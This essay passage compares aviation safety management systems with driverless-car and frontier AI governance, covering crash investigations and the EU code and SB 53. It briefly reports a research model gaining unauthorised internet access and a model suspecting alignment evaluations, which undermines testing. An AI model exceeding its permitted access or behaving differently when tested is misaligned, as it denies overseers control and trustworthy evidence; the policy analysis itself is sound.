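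Phoenix Air Group, a charter company, objected that no known study showed that SMSs reduce accidents. In reply, the FAA acknowledged "the lack of studies documenting reduced accident rates under SMS" and relied instead on the reasoning that finding hazards early prevents accidents. It also had testimonials, but from companies assessing their own decision to adopt an SMS. Six of the seven airlines that had commented before the FAA's original proposal, *Safety Management Systems for Part 121 Certificate Holders* (2010), reported positive results from their own systems, and a participant in the agency's voluntary programme later described a substantial drop in its main risk categories. No later study seems to have compared airline accident rates to test whether SMSs reduce them.

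### What accident investigators have found

Investigators can examine a single organisation in more detail than statisticians can. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has recommended SMSs since 1997, at first for shipping, and its recent investigations have covered several organisations that already had one.

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after the plane took off from Portland, Oregon. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair at the factory, and nobody had put them back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) finding that lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight had combined with ineffective FAA inspections and audits. Boeing already had a voluntary SMS. In *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the NTSB called for an independent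 review of the company's safety culture, with the findings used in the SMS that Boeing was developing to meet the new rule. It also wanted that SMS integrated with the company's quality system. An SMS that is separate from the system controlling factory work is poorly placed to detect errors such as missing bolts.

The January 2025 collision near Washington is harder to reconcile with the claim that SMS prevents accidents. An Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The NTSB made 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that the conditions for the accident had existed long before that night, according to the agency's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path. It then failed to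 act on data and repeated warnings that the collision risk was rising, as AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* recounts.

The FAA's air traffic organisation had an SMS, which the NTSB examined along with the organisation's safety culture. The agency had the information that hazard identification is supposed to produce, but failed to act on it by moving or closing the route. The Army, by contrast, had safety programmes that either depended on pilots' voluntary reports or gave too little information about near misses around the airport, according to Military Times' *FAA, Army failures contributed to fatal DC air collision report finds* (2026). The Army also had no flight monitoring programme, according to the radio station WCBM. The NTSB's presentation, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), proposed two recommendations to the Army aimed at a robust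 SMS for its helicopter operations in the area.

These cases are good evidence that an organisation with an SMS can still miss a hazard, or identify it and fail to act. They also show where a system broke down, which accident rates cannot. They are poor evidence of how often SMSs fail, because the NTSB investigates accidents, and an airline that uses its SMS to fix a bad approach procedure in time has no crash to investigate.

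Hindsight makes the cases harder to interpret. In 2020 a charter helicopter crashed at Calabasas, California, killing nine people. The operator had an SMS, but the NTSB found that it was less effective because it lacked a documented policy and safety assurance evaluations. The FAA lists this crash among those that an SMS could have prevented. It presumably means an SMS that the company actually used, which is reasonable, but on that reading an accident can count as support for the requirement whether or not the company had an SMS.

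Thomas describes the same reasoning in earlier literature. A 2006 review found that accidents had fallen less than expected after companies introduced SMSs. Most practitioners still believed that an "effective" SMS would reduce accidents, and blamed the disappointing results on companies that had not adopted one. They may have been right, but testing that explanation requires defining an effective SMS in advance. Otherwise, any accident could be explained by calling the company's SMS ineffective.

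### Paperwork, oversight and commitment

A common complaint is that SMS paperwork takes time from safety work. Thomas worries that the list of components keeps growing because few managers would dare to drop one, and that working on all of them leaves less effort for the ones that matter most, though nobody knows which those are. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney told the FAA that the required contents of a safety policy would produce a long legal document without changing how people behave.

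The FAA usually answers that a small company can have a simple SMS, with a notebook or whiteboard instead of software. But it expected the 29 airlines with nine or fewer aircraft to spend an average of $164,500 a year each. For all 54 small airlines with revenue data, the estimated cost was less than 2% of revenue. LifeFlight of Maine, an air ambulance service, later said that its own costs were about three times the FAA's estimate for the 2024 rule, but gave no breakdown that the agency could check. The FAA did soften that rule for small operators, which suggests that it took the complaint seriously.

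Critics also describe SMS as self-regulation. ICAO replies that the ordinary rules and inspections continue, but this only helps if the regulator is competent both to enforce those rules and to oversee SMSs. In Canada, for example, railways had been required to have SMSs since 2001, yet in 2013 the country's Auditor General reported that the transport department had completed only about a quarter of the SMS audits it had planned over three years. A follow-up audit in 2021 found better planning and more inspections, but the department still could not show that its oversight had made railways safer. It checked whether companies had the required processes, but not whether those processes worked. Neither audit shows that the old approach would have done better, since a department short of auditors might well be short of track inspectors too.

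Before the 2015 rule, several American companies also questioned whether the FAA's inspectors would have the training and capacity to assess so many systems. The FAA promised guidance and training. The door-plug investigation suggests that this was not enough, at least at Boeing, although traditional inspections failed there too. The Washington case is harder to answer, because the organisation that ignored the warnings was part of the FAA, which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control.

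Managers who care about safety may be the real cause of any improvement, and may simply tend to have an SMS as well. Darby (2013) raises this possibility, perhaps the most damaging one for a regulator, while discussing Thomas's review in *SMS Under the Microscope*, a column for the Flight Safety Foundation. He also suggests a version of the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave more safely because safety is on everyone's mind, whatever the system contains. Research on management commitment is also inconsistent. It was among the more common findings in the surveys, but one study of high-risk industries in Taiwan found that it had no direct effect.

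Defenders of SMS can argue that the framework is partly a way to create commitment, because it makes one senior person accountable for safety and has them sign for the worst risks. That probably helps a little. But a government can require a signature more easily than it can make managers care about safety, so good results from companies that adopted SMS voluntarily may not carry over to companies that are required to adopt it.

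Thomas himself defends SMS by comparing it to the parachute, which nobody has tested in a randomised trial. Some measures can be justified by what people already know. For example, an organisation has to find out what caused an accident to prevent a repeat, so it needs no experiment to justify an investigation. This argument is convincing for investigating accidents or reading hazard reports, but much less so for the whole package of documents, committees, indicators and audits, which has no immediate or obvious benefit and competes for money with better equipment or more training.

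Darby adds that few flight departments would agree to give an SMS to half their operations and withhold it from the other half. A regulator could have run something close to a randomized trial by phasing in its requirement at random. American commuter and charter operators had an average of 43 accidents a year from 2015 to 2019, so the half without an SMS would have had the 46 accidents needed to detect a halving in a little over two years. But a halving is optimistic. If an SMS prevented only the 35 accidents in 215 that the FAA identified, the comparison group would need about 540 accidents, and the trial would take 25 years.

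## Safety management systems as a model for AI governance, 2018 to 2026

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had not built the software to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. It had set the software not to use emergency braking once a collision was unavoidable and relied on the employee to react, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

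The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But Uber had made several decisions that made safety depend on her attention. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. In ICAO's terms, this change called for a risk assessment beforehand. Uber also had evidence of the hazard, since it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees and no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, but had no experience of safety management.

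The NTSB sorted these failings under the four components of an SMS and recommended that Uber finish setting one up. This is the clearest case of SMS moving from aviation to AI. Uber followed the advice and hired a specialist in aviation safety management to lead its operational safety team. It expected the full system to take four to five years. In the meantime, it put the second person back in the car, restored Volvo's automatic braking and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away.

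In a later summary, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB went further and wrote that an SMS "would have addressed all the issues" that made the testing unsafe. That claim is too confident, because Uber's own simulation indicated that software from September 2018 would have braked in time to prevent the crash, so better engineering might have been enough. An SMS would have given somebody the job of asking what happens when a pedestrian crosses in the wrong place while the operator is on the phone, but that person might not have persuaded managers who wanted more cars on the road.

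Aurora, another driverless-vehicle company, later bought the Uber unit. By June 2021 the NTSB had closed its recommendation with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action", though the agency's website dates the closure to April 2024. In an interview published by Aurora (2021), the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that only five other highway recommendations had received this rating since 2010. He credited the unit with setting up an SMS and promoting the idea to others. A month after the interview, Aurora's *Self Driving and SMS* (2021) still described a system under construction, so the NTSB seems to have rewarded effort more than results.

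### Driverless cars after Uber

Sumwalt had told other developers that they could adopt an SMS too and that "you do not have to have the crash first", as Transport Topics reported. Several did. Nuro's *Scaling Safety* describes a system whose risk management and assurance processes follow an FAA order. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's SMS in 2024, the first such audit in the American driverless industry, according to a company release on Business Wire.

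The Robot Report described a company-wide SMS at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, with all four components and an outside safety board, apparently while Cruise's robotaxis were still running. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits, stating in part that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. A law firm hired by the company found no intent to deceive. It blamed failed leadership, poor internal processes and an "us versus them" attitude, as reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). An SMS depends on staff reporting problems to managers and the company reporting them to outsiders such as regulators,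 and Cruise did this poorly even after a serious injury.

Governments have nevertheless started to require safety management systems (SMSs). The European Union included a manufacturer's SMS in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for such vehicles, which require an audited SMS covering the whole life of the driving system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs borrows aviation's term "accountable executive" for the person who approves the safety policy.

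The rules for driverless cars give the SMS a bigger role than it has in aviation. In meeting records reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the SMS, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Many of the technical rules that underlie SMS in aviation have no equivalent for driverless cars yet.

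No one will be able to judge the results for some time. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object to the version of the regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It fails only if more than a fifth of them object. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the draft by the law firm Sidley, predicts that the country will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations.

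Even within the driverless vehicle industry, the fit with aviation is open to question. *Developing a Safety Management System for the Automated Vehicle Industry*, by Wichner, Wishart and colleagues, notes that the proposed frameworks borrow heavily from aviation although the two industries differ in many ways. The paper, whose lead author works at Waymo, calls for a version designed for driverless vehicles.

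### Proposals for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Proposals for governing them usually cite aviation as a well-run industry and borrow part of its safety practice, without recommending adoption of Annex 19.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, take industry safety bodies as their model. They draw four lessons from voluntary safety work in aviation and four from nuclear power, and address most of their recommendations to consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up. A consortium can share what one company learns with its rivals, which an SMS inside a single company can't do. Each company still needs its own SMS, because somebody inside it has to find the problem and admit to it.

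*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, comes closer to the company-level model. It also has four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The first three fall mostly under ICAO's safety risk management pillar, while governance covers organisation and accountability. The framework's most useful departure from current practice is that developers would do much of the work before the final training run, when they can still change their plans cheaply.

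*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a later paper led by SaferAI, focuses on estimating risk. It objects that developers mainly measure what a model can do. A high score on a test of hacking skill indicates a source of risk, but for harm to occur, someone must also want to attack, choose a target and get past its defences. The paper calls for developers to write out each such path to harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of its steps, accounting for the dependence between them. In one arrangement it suggests, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for release.

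This would improve on the coloured matrix because a written path shows which step a safeguard is meant to block, though the numbers would still be uncertain. Touzet and colleagues also credit risk management with dramatic safety gains in aviation and nuclear power, but no one has established as strong a claim for SMS.

### Copying ICAO instead of the SMS

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would check whether each country's oversight of AI met international standards, and each country would regulate its own developers. Member states could then refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The paper cites ICAO as one precedent, along with the International Maritime Organization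 and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

The two ideas are independent. An international organisation could audit countries that license AI models without mentioning SMS, and a developer could set up an SMS without a treaty.

ICAO also has weaker enforcement powers than this proposal needs. It audits states and publishes findings, but other governments impose the penalties. The FAA, for example, assesses whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot add services to the United States. That threat works because airlines need to land in other countries. AI services cross borders as data, and customs officers would find it much harder to tell which products an uncertified model had helped design. Chips are easier to stop, so the export side of the proposal looks stronger than the import side.

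The slow pace of international regulation is another difficulty. The UN rules for driverless cars took about ten years to agree, and ICAO did not plan to use its audit questions on safety management until more than four years after Annex 19 first applied.

### Present AI rules beside the four components

Two sets of rules now require frontier developers to do things that resemble parts of an SMS, though neither uses the term. One is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies sign voluntarily to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The other is California's SB 53 (2025), which took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

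The table also includes OpenAI's account of its own practice, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The last column compares all this with Annex 19.

| Component | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's measures | What is missing |
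|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Written safety framework; responsibilities and resources allocated across the company | Published safety framework; internal governance to carry it out | None identified | One accountable executive for the whole system |
| Safety risk management | Identify and analyse systemic risks; decide whether they are acceptable; mitigate them | Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities; assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including from internal use | Safety cases; no live internet access in frontier training; power to halt a job's output within 35 seconds | Lesser hazards, which both sets of rules largely leave out |
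| Safety assurance | Monitoring after release; outside evaluation in many cases; yearly review of the framework; incident reports | Yearly review of the framework; incident reports; disclosure of any use of outside assessors | Models that continually test the containment; review before staff use and before release | A government authority that must accept the system |
| Safety promotion | Healthy risk culture; yearly notice of whistleblower policy | Whistleblower protection; anonymous internal reporting | None identified | Training for each person's part in the system |

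Risk management is the best-covered component, which is natural for companies that employ many engineers. The gap in the first row would be the easiest to close. The EU code spreads responsibility over directors, executives, risk staff and auditors, which is sound corporate practice, but naming one responsible person as well would take almost no effort. Uber's example suggests that it also matters whether anyone outside product development reports to that person, because the people building the product will talk mostly about the product.

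The gap in the third row is harder. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own framework, but no official has to find that framework adequate before the company releases a model. A company can therefore comply more easily if it writes an undemanding framework. The EU's arrangement is closer to aviation's because the AI Office receives signatories' frameworks and model reports and can ask questions, but the office does not approve models in advance either.

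Both sets of rules also focus on large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This focus reduces paperwork but leaves out many small events that an airline would log and count.

### Where the comparison with aviation strains

The most serious objection to using SMS as a model for AI governance is that aviation certified aircraft, pilots and airlines long before it had SMS. An airline flies a type of aircraft that an authority has approved, with licensed pilots, under a certificate that the authority can withdraw. A frontier AI developer needs no comparable certificate to train or release a model in California or the European Union, so an SMS there would have to provide safeguards that certification and licensing provide in aviation.

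The UN's driverless-car rules are a partial answer, since they also rely on the SMS where technical tests are lacking. But under those rules, a manufacturer's safety case must show that its system drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. Nobody has an equally simple benchmark for a general-purpose model that writes software, gives medical advice and answers questions about chemistry.

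Touzet and colleagues identify a deeper obstacle to certification. All five industries they surveyed combine probability estimates with firm guarantees that unacceptable events cannot happen under stated conditions. Engineers can give such guarantees because they designed the parts. AI developers train their models and lack a complete blueprint of how they work, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe systems. Until that research succeeds, an SMS for AI would manage risks that its own engineers understand poorly. It would probably achieve less as a result, but that hardly justifies doing without one.

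Aviation also has far more experience to learn from. The invented airline could watch unstable approaches because the industry has a rough idea how often they end badly. Suppose that one in 200,000 leads to an overrun. At 14 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings, the chance of an overrun on any landing is

$$\frac{14}{1000} \times \frac{1}{200{,}000} = 7 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 14 million. A developer can count the AI equivalent of an unstable approach, such as a model gaining internet access that it should not have. It has no good figure for the second fraction, because no such event has yet ended in a catastrophe. The count is still worth keeping. If it doubles after a change in training, something has probably got worse, even if nobody can say how much closer the company has come to disaster.

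Testing is cheaper for AI developers than for airlines. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in a million, a developer needs about 3 million runs without a failure. That is affordable for short tasks, but the result holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This weakens any assurance based on such tests.

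Another difference is that rival airlines share safety data. In the United States they pool anonymised flight data through a programme run with the FAA. Driverless-car companies have the same reasons to cooperate but have done it less well. Bauranov (2026) argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that since the Cruise crash, robotaxis have kept repeating the mistake of driving on after hitting someone. In one case a Waymo car caught on a metal barrier, kept going and scraped five parked vehicles.

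Law and habit can change this difference. Airlines share reports partly because the law protects them and partly because airlines have had decades of practice. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. California's SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports from public-records requests and requires the state to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. But California's protections mainly cover employees who speak up and the confidentiality of reports, and they fall short of Annex 19's general limits on using voluntary reports against the organisation. A company that expects its report to be used in a lawsuit will have its lawyers write it, and other companies will learn less from it.

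Some AI risks also come from people who intend harm, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. ICAO covers hijackers and saboteurs in a separate annex on security, and SMS does little against an opponent who studies the safeguards and looks for a way around them. A frontier developer would need both safety and security systems. The two can conflict, because safety staff want to publicise a weakness so that others can fix it, while security staff want to keep it secret.

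An SMS is also slow to set up. Uber's unit expected to need four to five years, during which a frontier developer may release a dozen models. The usual answer is to start with the parts that help immediately. Aurora advises beginning with a way to report concerns and a safety committee led by executives, and leaving a broad internal audit programme for later. For an AI company, management of change should also come early, because the decision to give a model internet access, or to let it work unsupervised overnight, can look as ordinary as Uber's decision to take the second person out of the car.
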